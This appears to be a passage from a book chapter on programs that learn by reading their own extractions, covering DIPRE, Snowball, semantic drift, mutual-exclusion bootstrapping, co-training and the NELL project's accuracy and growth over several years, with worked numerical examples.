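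Some research at this time studied how systems could learn to read with very little help. In *Empirical Studies in Learning to Read*, Freedman, Loper and colleagues (2010) gave a system a handful of examples of each concept and relation, along with a large collection of text, and tested how well it learned to recognise them using different methods. Unlike Learning Reader, such a system acquires reading skill from text, but people still supply the list of concepts and relations to look for.

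David Israel, who led one of the three teams, recalls in *Machine Reading* (2015) that DARPA planned the effort for five years but it lasted only three. His team concentrated on joint inference, which means making many uncertain decisions about a text together instead of one after another. None of these accounts describes a second round, in which a system used what it had learned from earlier texts to read new ones. DARPA could have used the question sets for such a round by asking each team to stop changing its system and let it keep reading.

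## Why do systems that learn from their own extractions go wrong?

Simpler programs than the ones DARPA funded had been running second and third rounds of reading since the 1990s. They searched large collections of text for one type of fact at a time. As in the toy example about singers, they used known examples to find phrases, then used those phrases to find new examples. Nobody had to approve each find, so these programs came closer than Cyc or the textbook readers to a loop that runs by itself. But a wrong find also became training material, and could lead to more wrong finds in the next round.

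### Five books

Sergey Brin designed DIPRE, an early program of this kind. Brin, Motwani and colleagues (1998) used it in *What can you do with a Web in your Pocket?* to compile a list of books from the web. They gave it five books by author and title, including Isaac Asimov's *The Robots of Dawn* and Charles Dickens's *Great Expectations*. DIPRE found web pages that mentioned these books and built patterns from the text before, between and after the author and title, along with the start of the page's address. One of its first patterns matched a list on a science fiction website, where each title was in bold and followed by "by" and the author's name.

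| Round | Mentions of known books | Patterns | Books found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 199 | 3 | 4,047 |
| 2 | 3,972 | 105 | 9,369 |
| 3 | 9,938 | 346 | 15,257 |

In a random sample from the final list, about 95 percent were real books, some of them missing from Amazon and other large catalogues, which is impressive for a system that started with five examples. If each total includes the books from earlier rounds, each book added in the first round led to about 1.3 more in the second, and each book added in the second led to about 1.2 more in the third. The multiplication factor k therefore appears to have been above 1, but we can't tell what it would be on a fixed collection, because the team searched different parts of the web in different rounds and used only pages containing the word "books" in the third.

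Most of the 4,047 books were science fiction because only two of the five seed books, both science fiction, produced any patterns in the first round. In the second round, DIPRE mistakenly listed 242 books by an author called "Conclusion". The team deleted these by hand and wondered what would have happened if it hadn't. Brin and colleagues thought that avoiding errors matters much more in a program like this than finding everything, because a false pattern produces many false entries.

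### Snowball's filter

Two years later, in *Snowball*, Agichtein and Gravano tried to make the program remove its own errors. Their system looked for the cities where organisations had their headquarters. It started with five pairs, such as Microsoft and Redmond, and read 142,000 newspaper articles. Separate software marked the names of organisations and places, so Snowball only had to match organisations to places.

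Like the program in the singer example, Snowball judged a new pattern by how often its results matched pairs the system had already accepted. Suppose the pattern is an organisation, a comma and then a place, and it matches three passages. Two of them produce pairs already accepted, Exxon with Irving and Intel with Santa Clara. The third, "invest in Microsoft, New York-based analyst Jane Smith said", wrongly pairs Microsoft with New York. Two of the three results match, so the pattern's confidence is 0.67.

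The system then worked out how far to trust each new pair:

confidence of a pair = 1 − (1 − confidence of pattern 1) × (1 − confidence of pattern 2) × …

If only one pattern produces a pair, and that pattern has a confidence of 0.67, the pair falls short of the 0.8 that Snowball required before using a pair as a seed. If two such patterns produce it, its confidence is 1 − 0.33 × 0.33, or about 0.89, which is enough. These figures assume that the passages match the patterns perfectly, since Snowball also lowered a pattern's contribution for an imperfect match.

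To check the results, Agichtein and Gravano examined 100 random pairs from each of several lists:

| List | Correct pairs out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Place mentioned most often alongside the organisation | 25 |
| DIPRE, adapted for newspaper text | 74 |
| Snowball, all candidates | 52 |
| Snowball, confidence of at least 0.8 | 93 |

The filter worked, but most of the mistakes it removed came from the name-marking software, which had labelled other words as organisations. Only one of Snowball's 48 errors paired a real organisation with a real but wrong place.

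For a learning loop, the change in results over several rounds matters more. DIPRE's results quickly got worse because nothing stopped its unreliable finds from becoming seeds. Snowball's results stayed stable over three rounds, which is good news about errors but less encouraging about growth, because the later rounds didn't improve the results much either.

### How poverty becomes a city

Semantic drift is the gradual shift of a learned category away from its intended meaning as errors lead to more errors. For example, a program collecting women's first names may add Iris and Rose, learn phrases that people use about the flowers, and start collecting other flower names. This can happen even if every sentence is true and the program matches every phrase correctly.

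Suppose a program is learning about cities from the seeds Paris and Rome, and its documents contain four useful phrases:

| Phrase | Words that fill the blank |
|---|---|
| mayor of X | Paris, Rome |
| lives in X | Paris, Rome, poverty, fear |
| fell into X | poverty, fear |
| freedom from X | poverty, fear |

Paris and Rome start with a score of 1, and poverty and fear start at 0. The program scores each phrase by adding up the scores of the words that fill its blank. It then gives each word a new score by adding up the scores of the phrases it fills.

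In the first round, "mayor of X" and "lives in X" each score 2, and the other phrases score 0. Paris and Rome appear in both phrases, so they get 4 each. Poverty and fear get 2 each, half as much as the cities, because they also appear in "lives in X".

In the second round, "mayor of X" scores 8, "lives in X" scores 12, and "fell into X" and "freedom from X" score 4 each. Paris gets 8 + 12 = 20, and poverty gets 12 + 4 + 4 = 20. After the third round, Paris has 120 and poverty has 160, so the program's best examples of a city are now poverty and fear.

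The problem comes from "lives in X", which occurs with both the cities and the words "poverty" and "fear". If the documents didn't contain it, "poverty" and "fear" would never have scored anything. Once they have a score, they and the two phrases that occur only with them add to each other's scores, while the cities have only one such phrase.

### Why the seed stops mattering

It would be natural to blame the seed and look for better examples than Paris and Rome. But the program ends up in the same place whichever words it starts from. The next table gives a city's score divided by a non-city's score, first with the original seed and then with poverty and fear as the seed:

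| Round | Seed: Paris and Rome | Seed: poverty and fear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Limit | 0.62 | 0.62 |

To see why, write c for the score of each city and p for the score of each non-city. One full round changes them as follows:

new c = 4c + 2p
new p = 2c + 6p

Two combinations of scores keep their proportions in this step. Both scores grow by a factor of 7.24 each round if p is 1.62 times c, and by a factor of 2.76 if p is −0.62 times c. Negative scores make no sense for words, but they are useful in the arithmetic. Any set of starting scores that treats the two cities alike and the two non-cities alike is a sum of these two combinations, and the seed determines only the amount of each. Because the first combination grows faster, the size of the second relative to the first is multiplied by 0.38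 each round. After five rounds, this relative size is less than 1 percent of what it was, and most of the information about which words people chose is lost.

Mathematicians call these combinations eigenvectors. In *Graph-based Analysis of Semantic Drift in Espresso-like Bootstrapping Algorithms*, Komachi and colleagues (2008) showed that the same thing happens in a simplified version of Espresso, an extractor that scores phrases and examples in turn. If ambiguous phrases connect everything, repeated scoring converges on the words and phrases most strongly linked to one another, whatever the seed. Practical systems also discard low-scoring finds each round, which changes the calculation and can delay the drift.

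A program can therefore look successful because the category people wanted happened to be the strongest one in the documents. If two more phrases, such as "flights to X" and "the streets of X", matched only Paris and Rome, cities would finish ahead by 1.62 to 1, even if the seed were poverty and fear.

Brin and colleagues used similar mathematics for a different purpose in the same paper. PageRank, their method for ranking web pages, passes scores along links until the ranking settles, and it reaches the same ranking from almost any starting scores. This is useful for a search engine, which needs one ranking of the whole web. But it is a serious problem for a program learning a category, because the seed specifies which category people had in mind.

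They also tried giving extra weight to one Stanford professor's home page throughout the calculation, and pages loosely related to him rose in the ranking. The same method helps with the cities. After each round, the program can scale its scores to add up to 1 and average them with the original seed scores, scaled the same way. Paris and Rome then stay ahead of poverty and fear by about 3.4 to 1, however long the program runs. Komachi and colleagues also found less drift with methods that limit how far scores spread from the seed. But real cities with few links to Paris or Rome also score poorly, so the program depends more on the examples people gave it and learns less from what it finds itself.

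### Making categories compete

Another remedy is to learn several categories at once and forbid them to overlap. Curran and colleagues proposed this in 2007 under the name mutual exclusion bootstrapping. Murphy and Curran's *Experiments in Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping* explains that each category has its own loop, and the program assigns each word or phrase only to the first category whose loop selects it. If two loops select the same word or phrase in the same round, the program discards it.

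In the example, people could add a category of hardships with poverty and fear as its seeds. The pattern "lives in X" would then match both categories, so the program would discard it, removing the only connection between cities and hardships. Mutual exclusion is a coupling constraint, a rule that links several things a system is learning so that a mistake in one shows up as a conflict with another. NELL later relied on many such rules.

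The method assumes that each word belongs to only one category, which Murphy and Curran call "clearly false". French, for example, is both a nationality and a language. The method may also discard a phrase that is a good guide to one category because the words it finds have other meanings. It therefore suits very large collections, where a program can lose some useful evidence and still have enough. Their program used counts of short word sequences from a trillion words of web text.

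The method also requires people to think of a competing category wherever a category might drift. The researchers used "stop classes", categories that exist only to block known kinds of drift. They ran the program with its categories in ten random orders and measured the accuracy of the top 50 words in each category. Average accuracy was 69 percent without stop classes and 75 percent with them. Changing the order typically moved the result by about 3 points, so the improvement is probably real.

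The amount of surrounding text mattered much more. With two words on each side of the blank, accuracy was 78 percent. With only one word on the left, it fell to 49 percent. A phrase like "mayor of X" becomes "of X", which matches almost anything, and competition between categories couldn't make up for such weak evidence.

### Phrases with two blanks to check

If short, vague phrases cause drift, more specific ones ought to prevent it. In *Semantic Class Learning from the Web with Hyponym Pattern Linkage Graphs*, Kozareva, Riloff and Hovy (2008) used a single pattern that contained both the category name and a known member, such as "countries such as China and X". The two words clarify each other's meaning. Ford could be a car or a president, but after "presidents such as" it can only be a president. The program sent the phrase to Google, collected the words that followed, and searched again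 with each of them in place of China.

At first they accepted everything the program found, which they called "reckless bootstrapping". They expected such a specific pattern to stay accurate, but it didn't:

| Category | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 80% | 57% | 21% | 16% |
| US states | 79% | 21% | 18% | none |
| Singers | 91% | 87% | 86% | 83% |
| Fish | 76% | 64% | 54% | 54% |

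Some errors came from misread lists. From the text "In countries such as China U.S. Policy is failing", the program extracted "U.S. Policy" as a country. Other errors came from broken words and from names cut off in Google's short extracts.

Drift explains only part of the fall in accuracy. There are only 50 states, and the researchers' list had only 194 countries, so a program that has found most of them can add little except mistakes. Accuracy fell more slowly for singers and fish, which are much larger categories. This is another form of the depletion problem from the chain-reaction model. As the correct answers run out, a loop that keeps accepting finds will accept more and more wrong ones.

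Kozareva and colleagues then let the program finish searching and ranked everything it had found. Their best method scored each candidate by how often it led to others when the program put it in the pattern. "Countries such as Laos and" turns up many more names, while "countries such as U.S. Policy and" should turn up almost none. The top 150 candidates were all correct, as were 90 percent of the top 200, but accuracy across all 323 was only 57 percent. The ranking moved most of the errors toward the bottom but didn't remove them, so somebody still had to decide where to cut the list.

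PageRank was less accurate than the simple count on long lists of the same candidates in all four categories. Among the top 116 fish, for example, 59 percent were correct with PageRank, compared with 80 percent with the simple count. This fits the finding that passing scores around repeatedly favours whatever is most strongly connected, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

With fixed category names, the program could only find words that people list directly after "countries" or "fish". In *Learning and Evaluating the Content and Structure of a Term Taxonomy* (Kozareva, Hovy and Riloff, 2009), the program also learned new category names. It might learn from "animals such as lions and X" that tigers are animals. It would then search for "X such as lions and tigers", find "mammals" and "predators", and use the best of the new names to look for more animals.

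This introduced a new way to drift, because a name like "species" also covers plants. To keep the search on animals, the program compared the hit counts of two phrases, such as "animals such as birds" and "birds such as animals". It accepted "birds" only if the first phrase had at least 50 hits and at least four times as many as the second. Even with this test, "specie", apparently a clipped form of "species", came third in the program's list of animal categories.

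Over ten rounds, the number of animal words grew from 396 to 913 while accuracy fell from 79 to 71 percent, so the number of correct words rose from about 313 to 648. The true accuracy was probably higher, since the researchers' reference list left out some real animals. This is accumulation in the sense used in earlier chapters, and the program achieved it with one category name, one example and no human corrections between rounds.

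But learning showed no sign of speeding up. The first round added 396 words, and the nine later rounds added only 52, 5, 139, 71, 45, 37, 10, 15 and 143. The yield seems to have depended on whether the program happened to choose a productive category name. Learning new names gave it new places to search, much as Mitchell hoped new relations would do for NELL, but it did not make each search more productive than the last.

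### Separate kinds of evidence

All these programs judge a word by the text around it. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (1998), Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell used two kinds of evidence that could correct each other to identify the home pages of university courses. One classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) used the words on a page, and the other used the words in links pointing to it.

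People labelled 12 pages to start training the classifiers. Each classifier then labelled the pages it was most confident about, and both learned from the enlarged set. For example, a link to a page with an unusual layout might contain the words "CS 101 home page". The link classifier could use those words to label the page correctly, and the page classifier could then learn to recognize that layout. Together, the two classifiers had an error rate of 5.0 percent, compared with 11.1 percent for classifiers trained only on the original 12 pages.

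The same idea works for names. Agichtein and Gravano mention a system that recognised companies both by spelling, such as the ending "Corp.", and by context. If a name ending in "Corp." appears after "shares of", the system can learn that company names follow "shares of" and use that phrase to find companies with less obvious names.

Co-training depends on two assumptions. Each kind of evidence has to be good enough to do the job alone, at least in principle. The two also have to be independent once we know the right answer: among course pages, the words on a page must give no further clue to the words in its links, and the same must hold among other pages. In symbols, with x₁ and x₂ for the two kinds of evidence and y for the correct label:

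P(x₁, x₂ | y) = P(x₁ | y) × P(x₂ | y)

Agreement between two classifiers is stronger evidence that they are right when their errors are independent. Suppose each classifier is wrong about 10 percent of pages. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81 percent of pages and both are wrong on 1 percent, so they agree on 82 percent of pages and about 1.2 percent of their shared answers are wrong. If they instead make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on every page, and 10 percent of their shared answers are wrong. A system that ranked pairs of classifiers only by how often they agreed would therefore rank the second pair higher.

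Real evidence is rarely fully independent. Financial journalists may write both "Corp." and "shares of" more often than other writers. The two clues would then appear together for large listed companies, and the system would learn little about small family firms. Snowball's confidence formula has a similar weakness because it assumes that patterns make mistakes independently. If two patterns, each with a confidence of 0.67, match sentences copied from the same press release, the system counts one piece of evidence twice and raises its confidence from 0.67 to 0.89.

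### Agreement and truth

These remedies all check whether a new belief agrees with other beliefs or with other text. Agreement is often a good sign, because there are many ways to be wrong and unrelated mistakes seldom match, but it can't show that a belief is true. Suppose Snowball had wrongly recorded early on that Microsoft's headquarters were in New York. The comma pattern would have matched the system's beliefs in all three example passages, and the pattern's confidence would have been 1 instead of 0.67. Snowball would also have lowered its confidence in any pattern that correctly placed Microsoft in Redmond.

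More reading might correct the mistake, since newspapers would keep mentioning Redmond, but that would depend on how much weight the system gave new evidence. Snowball gave a pattern's old confidence and its new confidence equal weight. A system that puts more weight on the old confidence is harder to mislead with one bad batch of articles, but it takes longer to correct an error. No setting is right in every case, because the disagreement alone doesn't show whether the old or the new evidence is wrong. If most documents repeat the same mistake, further reading will make the system more confident in it.

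Adding more consistency rules doesn't remove this limit. If a program has correctly sorted a thousand words into cities and hardships, with no overlap, and somebody swaps the two labels, no word is in both categories, so the rule against overlap is still satisfied. Only the seed shows that Paris belongs with the cities, and the program can lose that evidence too if it treats the seed as one more belief it may revise.

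A system that learns from its own extractions needs outside information about which of its beliefs are true, and in these experiments people supplied it. Brin's team deleted the books that listed "Conclusion" as the author. Agichtein and Gravano chose Snowball's settings by testing them on a separate set of articles and checking the answers against a business directory. People who knew where categories tended to drift chose the stop classes. Some systems could get this information without people, for instance by predicting a result and then measuring it. A program that only reads has to get it from new documents, which help most when their mistakes are unrelated to its own. Its own output can't provide this information, and the same problem appears in language models as model collapse.

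## Did NELL become a better reader by reading the web?

The Never-Ending Language Learner, or NELL, combined several of these remedies and ran for years instead of a few rounds. Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University started it in January 2010 and intended it to run indefinitely. In *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010) gave it two daily tasks, to extract more facts from the web and to learn to read better than it had the day before. They proposed testing its reading by whether it could go back to the previous day's text and extract more facts with fewer mistakes.

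A growing knowledge base wouldn't be enough to pass that check. NELL's developers later ran a version of the check on knowledge bases from several years, so NELL provides the best early evidence on whether a system can become a better reader by reading.

### One round of learning

For NELL's first long run, people supplied 123 categories, such as cities and musicians, and 55 relations, such as which team plays which sport, with 10 to 15 examples of each. Four modules then worked from one shared knowledge base. The phrase module learned patterns such as "mayor of X" from 2 billion sentences. The list module searched the web for known examples and looked for similar items in the lists and tables it found. The spelling module learned what different kinds of names look like, such as university names often ending in "college". The rule module looked for regularities among the stored facts.

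Each round, or iteration, had three steps:

1. The modules proposed new statements and gave each one a probability.
2. A program called the Knowledge Integrator decided which statements to accept. It accepted a statement if one module gave it a probability above 0.9 or if several modules proposed it, unless it conflicted with what NELL already believed.
3. The modules retrained themselves on the enlarged knowledge base, and the next round began.

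NELL learned in this way that the Fording River is a river. The phrase module proposed it because of the words around the name, and the spelling module proposed it because of the name itself. The probability from either module alone might have been too low for NELL to accept it. The phrase module calculated the probability as 1 − 0.5ᶜ, where c is the number of accepted patterns that had matched the name. Three patterns gave 0.875, too low without support from another module, and four gave 0.94. Once NELL had accepted the Fording River, both modules could use it as an example of a river.

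Later versions of NELL had more modules. *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) describes one that used web searches to check statements, one that classified images, and one that represented words as lists of numbers, so that words with similar meanings had similar lists. Later versions could also withdraw beliefs, unlike the 2010 version.

NELL had tens of millions of names and phrases, which made about 10¹⁷ possible statements relating one to another. That was too many to consider them all, so each module could propose only a limited number per round. When a belief changed, the integrator rechecked only the beliefs directly linked to it, so a correction could take several rounds to reach everything it affected.

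### Five kinds of constraint

Mitchell, in *Never Ending Language Learning*, gives an example of drift much like the one about poverty, in which a program that learns only about cities comes to include denial and anxiety. NELL's main protection against this kind of drift was to learn thousands of things together and link them with five kinds of coupling constraint:

| Constraint | Example |
|---|---|
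| Modules should agree | The phrase and spelling modules should give the same answer about whether Pittsburgh is a city |
| A narrower category lies inside a broader one | Every beverage is a food |
| Some categories exclude each other | No beverage is a city |
| A relation accepts only certain types | "Zoo in city" must connect a zoo to a city |
| Beliefs should fit learned rules | An athlete on a hockey team should play hockey |

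Suppose the phrase module proposes that denial is a city. The spelling module may find little resemblance between the word and city names. If NELL already lists denial as an emotion, and people have declared that no emotion is a city, the integrator can also use that conflict to reject the proposal. The word can then serve as a counterexample when the phrase module retrains, lowering the module's confidence in patterns that match both cities and emotions.

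By 2018, NELL was learning more than 4,100 functions, such as how to recognise a city from its spelling, with over a million constraints between them. It treated most constraints as penalties, so strong evidence could override them. Mitchell and colleagues considered these constraints the main reason NELL could learn so much from so few examples. But NELL learned only the rules from its own reading, while people had to specify which categories excluded each other and what types each relation accepted.

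### Learned rules and new relations

The rules let NELL use stored facts to read better. One rule was that if a company belongs to an economic sector, there is a 0.9 probability that its competitor does too. Suppose NELL has read that Toyota competes with GM and that GM makes cars. It can infer that Toyota is also in the car industry without finding a sentence that says so. The phrase module can then look for sentences that mention Toyota and cars together, and learn new ways writers describe a company's business.

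By 2018, NELL had learned hundreds of thousands of such rules. Mitchell argued that learning to read and learning rules each make a system better at the other. This is a plausible way for learning to compound, but it can spread errors just as easily. In the 2010 run, a person rejected NELL's proposed rule that any blog in the media business is a newspaper in New York.

NELL could also propose relations that people had not given it. For each pair of categories, such as drugs and diseases, a program collected sentences that mentioned a known member of each, like "Prozac may cause migraines." It grouped similar wordings and treated each group as a candidate relation, in this case between a drug and its side effect. A trained classifier and then a person removed the bad candidates.

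This process added 62 relations, including which clothes go together and which materials people use for parts of buildings. NELL then found thousands of examples of clothes that go together, such as a tuxedo jacket and a tie.

But NELL invented only a small share of its relations. By 2018 it had 461, of which 55 dated from the 2010 run and 62 were NELL's inventions. People apparently added most of the other 344. A newer program grouped verbs by meaning and proposed 86,000 possible relations, far more than NELL's hardware and software could handle. The team considered asking NELL's Twitter followers to choose the interesting ones.

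### The first 67 days

Carlson and colleagues let NELL run for 67 days in early 2010, during which it completed 66 iterations. People gave it almost no help apart from a few minutes spent checking each batch of proposed rules. It accepted 242,453 beliefs. Judges checked 100 random beliefs from each third of the run:

| Iterations | Beliefs added | Precision | Correct beliefs added (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
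| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | 79,700 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | 55,300 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | 43,400 |

Overall precision was about 74 percent, so NELL had gained roughly 178,000 correct beliefs, an impressive result from a few thousand examples. By the end, however, it was gaining correct beliefs only about half as fast as at the start, and the number of false beliefs it added per period had grown from about 9,000 to 33,000.

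Carlson and colleagues attributed the decline to NELL having found the easiest facts early and to some of its mistakes having led to more. For example, NELL had correctly classified cookies as baked goods, but it also found the word in sentences about web browsers, where "cookies are enabled". The phrase module learned "X are enabled in" as a pattern for baked goods and proposed "persistent cookies". The spelling module also classified the phrase as a baked good because it ended in "cookies". The integrator counted this as support from two modules, although both had made the same mistake about "cookies".

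The error rate also varied widely between categories. In samples of 25 beliefs per period, all the record labels were correct throughout the run. For card games, precision fell from 40 percent to 20 percent and then to zero. NELL had found casino spam and was collecting phrases such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list". It added 2,472 supposed card games in the last third of the run, more than twice as many as in the first two-thirds.

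The table can't tell us whether NELL's reading was getting worse, because the later versions had harder facts left to find.

### Seven years of growth

By July 10, 2017, NELL had completed 1,064 iterations and held about 117 million beliefs. It rated 3.81 million of them high-confidence, because one module had given the statement a probability of at least 0.9 or several modules had proposed it independently. The rest were mostly candidates with weaker evidence.

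Mitchell and colleagues did not check a random sample of the 3.81 million beliefs, so we don't know how many were correct. But if even 5 percent were, NELL had more correct beliefs than at the end of the 2010 run. The true share was almost certainly much higher, so NELL clearly accumulated knowledge.

It is harder to tell whether learning sped up. Carnegie Mellon University's *Never-Ending Learning for Deep Understanding of Natural Language* (2017), a final report to the project's funders, gives 15 million beliefs and about 350,000 high-confidence ones when the funding began in October 2012. An earlier version of the 2018 paper, *Never-Ending Learning* (2015), gives 89 million and 2 million for November 2014. These figures imply the following rates:

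| Period | New beliefs per year | New high-confidence beliefs per year |
|---|---|---|
| January 2010 to October 2012 | 5.5 million | 0.13 million |
| October 2012 to November 2014 | 35 million | 0.8 million |
| November 2014 to July 2017 | 11 million | 0.7 million |

NELL gained high-confidence beliefs about six times as fast in the second period as in the first. In the last period, its stock of these beliefs nearly doubled, but the rate at which it gained them fell slightly. If knowledge had driven the earlier speed-up, the rate should have kept rising as NELL learned more. In the growth equation dK/dt = cKᵃ, the exponent a would be close to zero or slightly below it for the last period.

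Mitchell and colleagues plotted NELL's growth against iterations, which makes it look faster than it was. An iteration took about one day in the 2010 run, averaged two days up to November 2014, and took more than five days after that. NELL gained about 2,300 high-confidence beliefs per iteration before November 2014 and 10,200 afterwards, more than four times as many. The daily gain rose by only about 65 percent, and only because growth was slow before October 2012.

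The developers also made many changes during the years when growth sped up. *NELL2RDF*, a 2018 paper by Giménez-García, Duarte and colleagues, records that they switched to a different implementation of the phrase module in 2013 and replaced the original rule module. In a 2013 reply to a user, *Found a bug and questions about meaning of some predicates*, Kisiel mentions that the team had just added more categories and relations. Each change gave NELL more to find, whether or not its existing knowledge was helping.

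Later bursts of learning also followed the developers' work. One began at iteration 883, when they fixed a bug that had been clogging the phrase module's queue of new beliefs. Another came at iteration 1018, after they removed many beliefs that no longer had support. The biggest change was at iteration 1036, when they roughly doubled the text available to the phrase module. Growth had nearly stagnated before then, and one of NELL's engineers thought that new text and new relations were the key to restarting it. He described growth over the whole run as roughly linear.

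### Testing old versions of NELL

To test whether NELL had become a better reader, the team took its knowledge bases from 12 dates, from iteration 166 to iteration 1026 in November 2016. They retrained the reading modules on each one and used them to extract facts from the web. They used 31 predicates (18 categories and 13 relations) from NELL's original ontology and took the 1,000 most confident predictions for each predicate.

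Checking all of those predictions would have taken too long. For each predicate and date, people graded the top 10, another 20 from ranks 11 to 100, and 20 more from ranks 101 to 1,000. Many predictions appeared on several lists, so people graded only about 11,000.

The team scored the lists by mean average precision, which is higher when correct answers are nearer the top. Suppose NELL makes five predictions about rivers, and the first, third and fourth are correct. At each correct answer, we calculate the share of predictions so far that are correct: 1 out of 1, 2 out of 3, and 3 out of 4. The average of these shares is 0.81. If the same five predictions were listed with the two mistakes first, the average would be 0.48. Mean average precision is the mean of these averages across all the predicates.

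NELL's score rose from about 0.30 to 0.55, a large improvement across many subjects. The score depends on the order of the predictions as well as their correctness, so 0.55 doesn't mean that 55 percent of them were correct. Later versions were better at identifying which facts to trust. The rise in the score is much better evidence of improved reading than the size of the knowledge base is.

### Was the software the same?

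For most of the test, it probably was. The first ten knowledge bases dated from November 2014 or earlier, and the team tested them on the same cached pages and on the web as it was in November 2014. They must have run these tests at about the same time, because the live web can't be searched as it was at an earlier date. They presumably used NELL's current software for all ten and changed only the knowledge base, although neither version of the paper says so explicitly.

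The last two results are less comparable with the first ten. For November 2015 and November 2016, the team used the web as it was on those dates, so they must have run the tests later. The text had changed, and the software may have changed too, since Carnegie Mellon University lists several modules that the team added between 2012 and 2017, including the one that represents words as numbers. Any difference in the results could come from better software or easier text, as well as from what NELL had learned.

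NELL's text collection doubled at iteration 1036, after the last test, so the increase can't have caused the higher scores. It affects only the growth figures for 2017.

Even in the first ten tests, the knowledge bases reflected the software that had produced them. Suppose engineers add a module in 2013 that finds 100,000 correct facts. An older module retrained on the 2014 knowledge base will learn from those facts and may read better than it would have with the 2012 one, but the facts came from the module the engineers added. The test therefore gives fairly good evidence that a better knowledge base makes a better reader, but it doesn't show that NELL could have built the better knowledge base without its developers.

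The test may also have rewarded NELL for remembering facts. The team called the predictions "novel", but the only ones they describe leaving out are those that people had given feedback on. If the lists included facts already in the knowledge base, later versions had an advantage. A version that had stored 800 rivers and trained on them could put many of them at the top of its list, which would raise its score even if it was no better at finding rivers it had never seen.

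The team could have checked this by counting only the predictions they had already graded that were missing from all 12 knowledge bases. Testing a version reset to the original examples would also have helped. The earliest version they tested had already been through 166 iterations, so we have no baseline score from a system that had learned nothing by reading.

### How much people helped

People corrected NELL throughout its run, mostly by marking beliefs as false on its website. They made 85,088 corrections in its first 802 iterations, an average of about 48 a day. That was few compared with the millions of beliefs NELL held, but roughly 40 times the number of examples people supplied at the start of the 2010 run, assuming about a dozen for each category and relation.

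The team left corrected items out of the test, so NELL couldn't score higher by repeating people's corrections. But a correction can also lower NELL's confidence in the pattern behind a mistake, such as "X are enabled in", and the team couldn't remove that effect from the retrained modules.

The timing of the corrections suggests that they mattered a great deal. Of the corrections NELL had received by late 2014, 31 percent came in a single burst between iterations 100 and 166, soon after the run in which its precision had fallen to 57 percent. The 2015 version of the paper reports the precision of the ten most confident predictions for each predicate. On this measure, NELL did relatively well at iteration 166 but worse at every test from iteration 261 to 731. The authors thought the corrections had probably improved its precision temporarily.

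If that is right, then for more than 500 iterations NELL's own reading did less for its most confident predictions than that burst of human help had. Precision eventually rose, reaching 0.85 in November 2014. By then people were correcting NELL less often, so more corrections alone can't explain the later improvement. This is the best evidence that NELL produced some of the improvement itself, but we can't tell how much, because the team never ran a copy of NELL without human feedback.

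The developers repaired the knowledge base in other ways. Giménez-García and colleagues list one component that applied edits from people's spreadsheets and another that cleaned up the effects of old bugs, because NELL couldn't do this automatically. In 2010, the developers restructured the knowledge base so that one word could have several meanings, such as apple the fruit and Apple the company, a change NELL couldn't have made itself by reading more.

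### Where NELL got stuck

NELL found most of the world's countries in its first few hundred iterations but kept searching for more. When Mitchell and colleagues wrote their 2018 paper, it had found no useful new countries for a year and had not detected this. Similarly, once NELL had found the real planets, it began to propose "counter earth" and "asteroid ida".

Larger categories ran out of easy members. NELL first learned common emotions such as gladness and loneliness, but later it found "cavilingness" and "incredible lightness", along with phrases that weren't emotions. NELL depended on redundancy, so it learned facts that many pages repeated before facts that few pages mentioned. This is the depletion effect from the chain-reaction model, and Mitchell and colleagues thought it was probably unavoidable for any system that never stops learning. They hoped that a program that could understand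 individual sentences would need less repetition.

NELL had trouble correcting some mistakes. It rightly learned that "quarterback" and "first base" are positions in a sports team, but it also wrongly learned that phrases ending in "layer" usually refer to positions, so it added "defence layer" and "cloud layer". Some phrases ending in "layer" do refer to positions, which made the pattern look reasonable, and each wrong example then gave the spelling module more evidence for it. NELL had no easy way to discover the mistake, though a person could have explained it in a sentence.

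NELL's accuracy therefore varied greatly between categories. Precision was above 95 percent for the 1,000 most confident predictions about rivers and about body parts, but well below 50 percent for machine learning authors, because NELL tended to include computer scientists who worked in other areas. Mitchell and colleagues thought that adding a category for researchers in human-computer interaction would help, since NELL could use its members as examples of people who were not machine learning authors. Again, a person would have had to notice the problem and add the category.

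The team did find a clever way for NELL to estimate its own accuracy. Suppose two modules with error rates e₁ and e₂ answer the same yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂

Three modules form three pairs, which give three equations, enough to find the three error rates without anyone checking the answers. If the pairs agree on 74, 66 and 62 percent of cases, the modules must be wrong in 10, 20 and 30 percent, provided each does better than chance.

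NELL's modules often made the same mistakes, so the team adjusted the method to allow for this. For 15 categories, the adjusted method's estimates were within 0.01 of the true accuracy on average. A system could use such estimates to decide where it most needed help. But the team had not yet built the method into NELL's routine operation, and the method still assumes that most modules are better than chance.

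Other limits were part of the design. NELL found names and phrases in text using a fixed procedure that reading could not improve. It also had trouble with facts that change over time. A page from 2010 and a page from 2017 might name different presidents of the same country, and both could be right. Carnegie Mellon University considered this one of the hardest remaining problems, along with judging whether a statement on the web is true.

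### Upward or downward spiral?

In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell used NELL to illustrate a general problem with learning by reading. A program needs knowledge to read well, and it gets most of its knowledge by reading. Ideally, easy texts would give it enough knowledge for harder ones. In practice, he wrote, a program tends to pick up false beliefs, which make it misread more text and pick up more false beliefs. He pointed out that NELL had confidence in only about 3 percent of its beliefs and relied on people to remove nonsense, such as the belief that Nepal is also known as the United States.

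The 3 percent figure is accurate but somewhat misleading, because most of the other 97 percent were candidates that NELL had not accepted, and a careful system may have to consider many bad candidates to find a few good ones. Russell's point about human help is much stronger. NELL's precision was falling quickly in 2010, when it had little help, and the team corrected it heavily before the first of their reading tests. We don't know whether it would have recovered on its own.

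Russell considered the basic process sound and thought it might work with more hand-entered knowledge at the start, richer ways to represent facts and better handling of uncertainty. That is close to Lenat's plan for Cyc, which had a great deal of hand-entered knowledge and still didn't start to improve itself.

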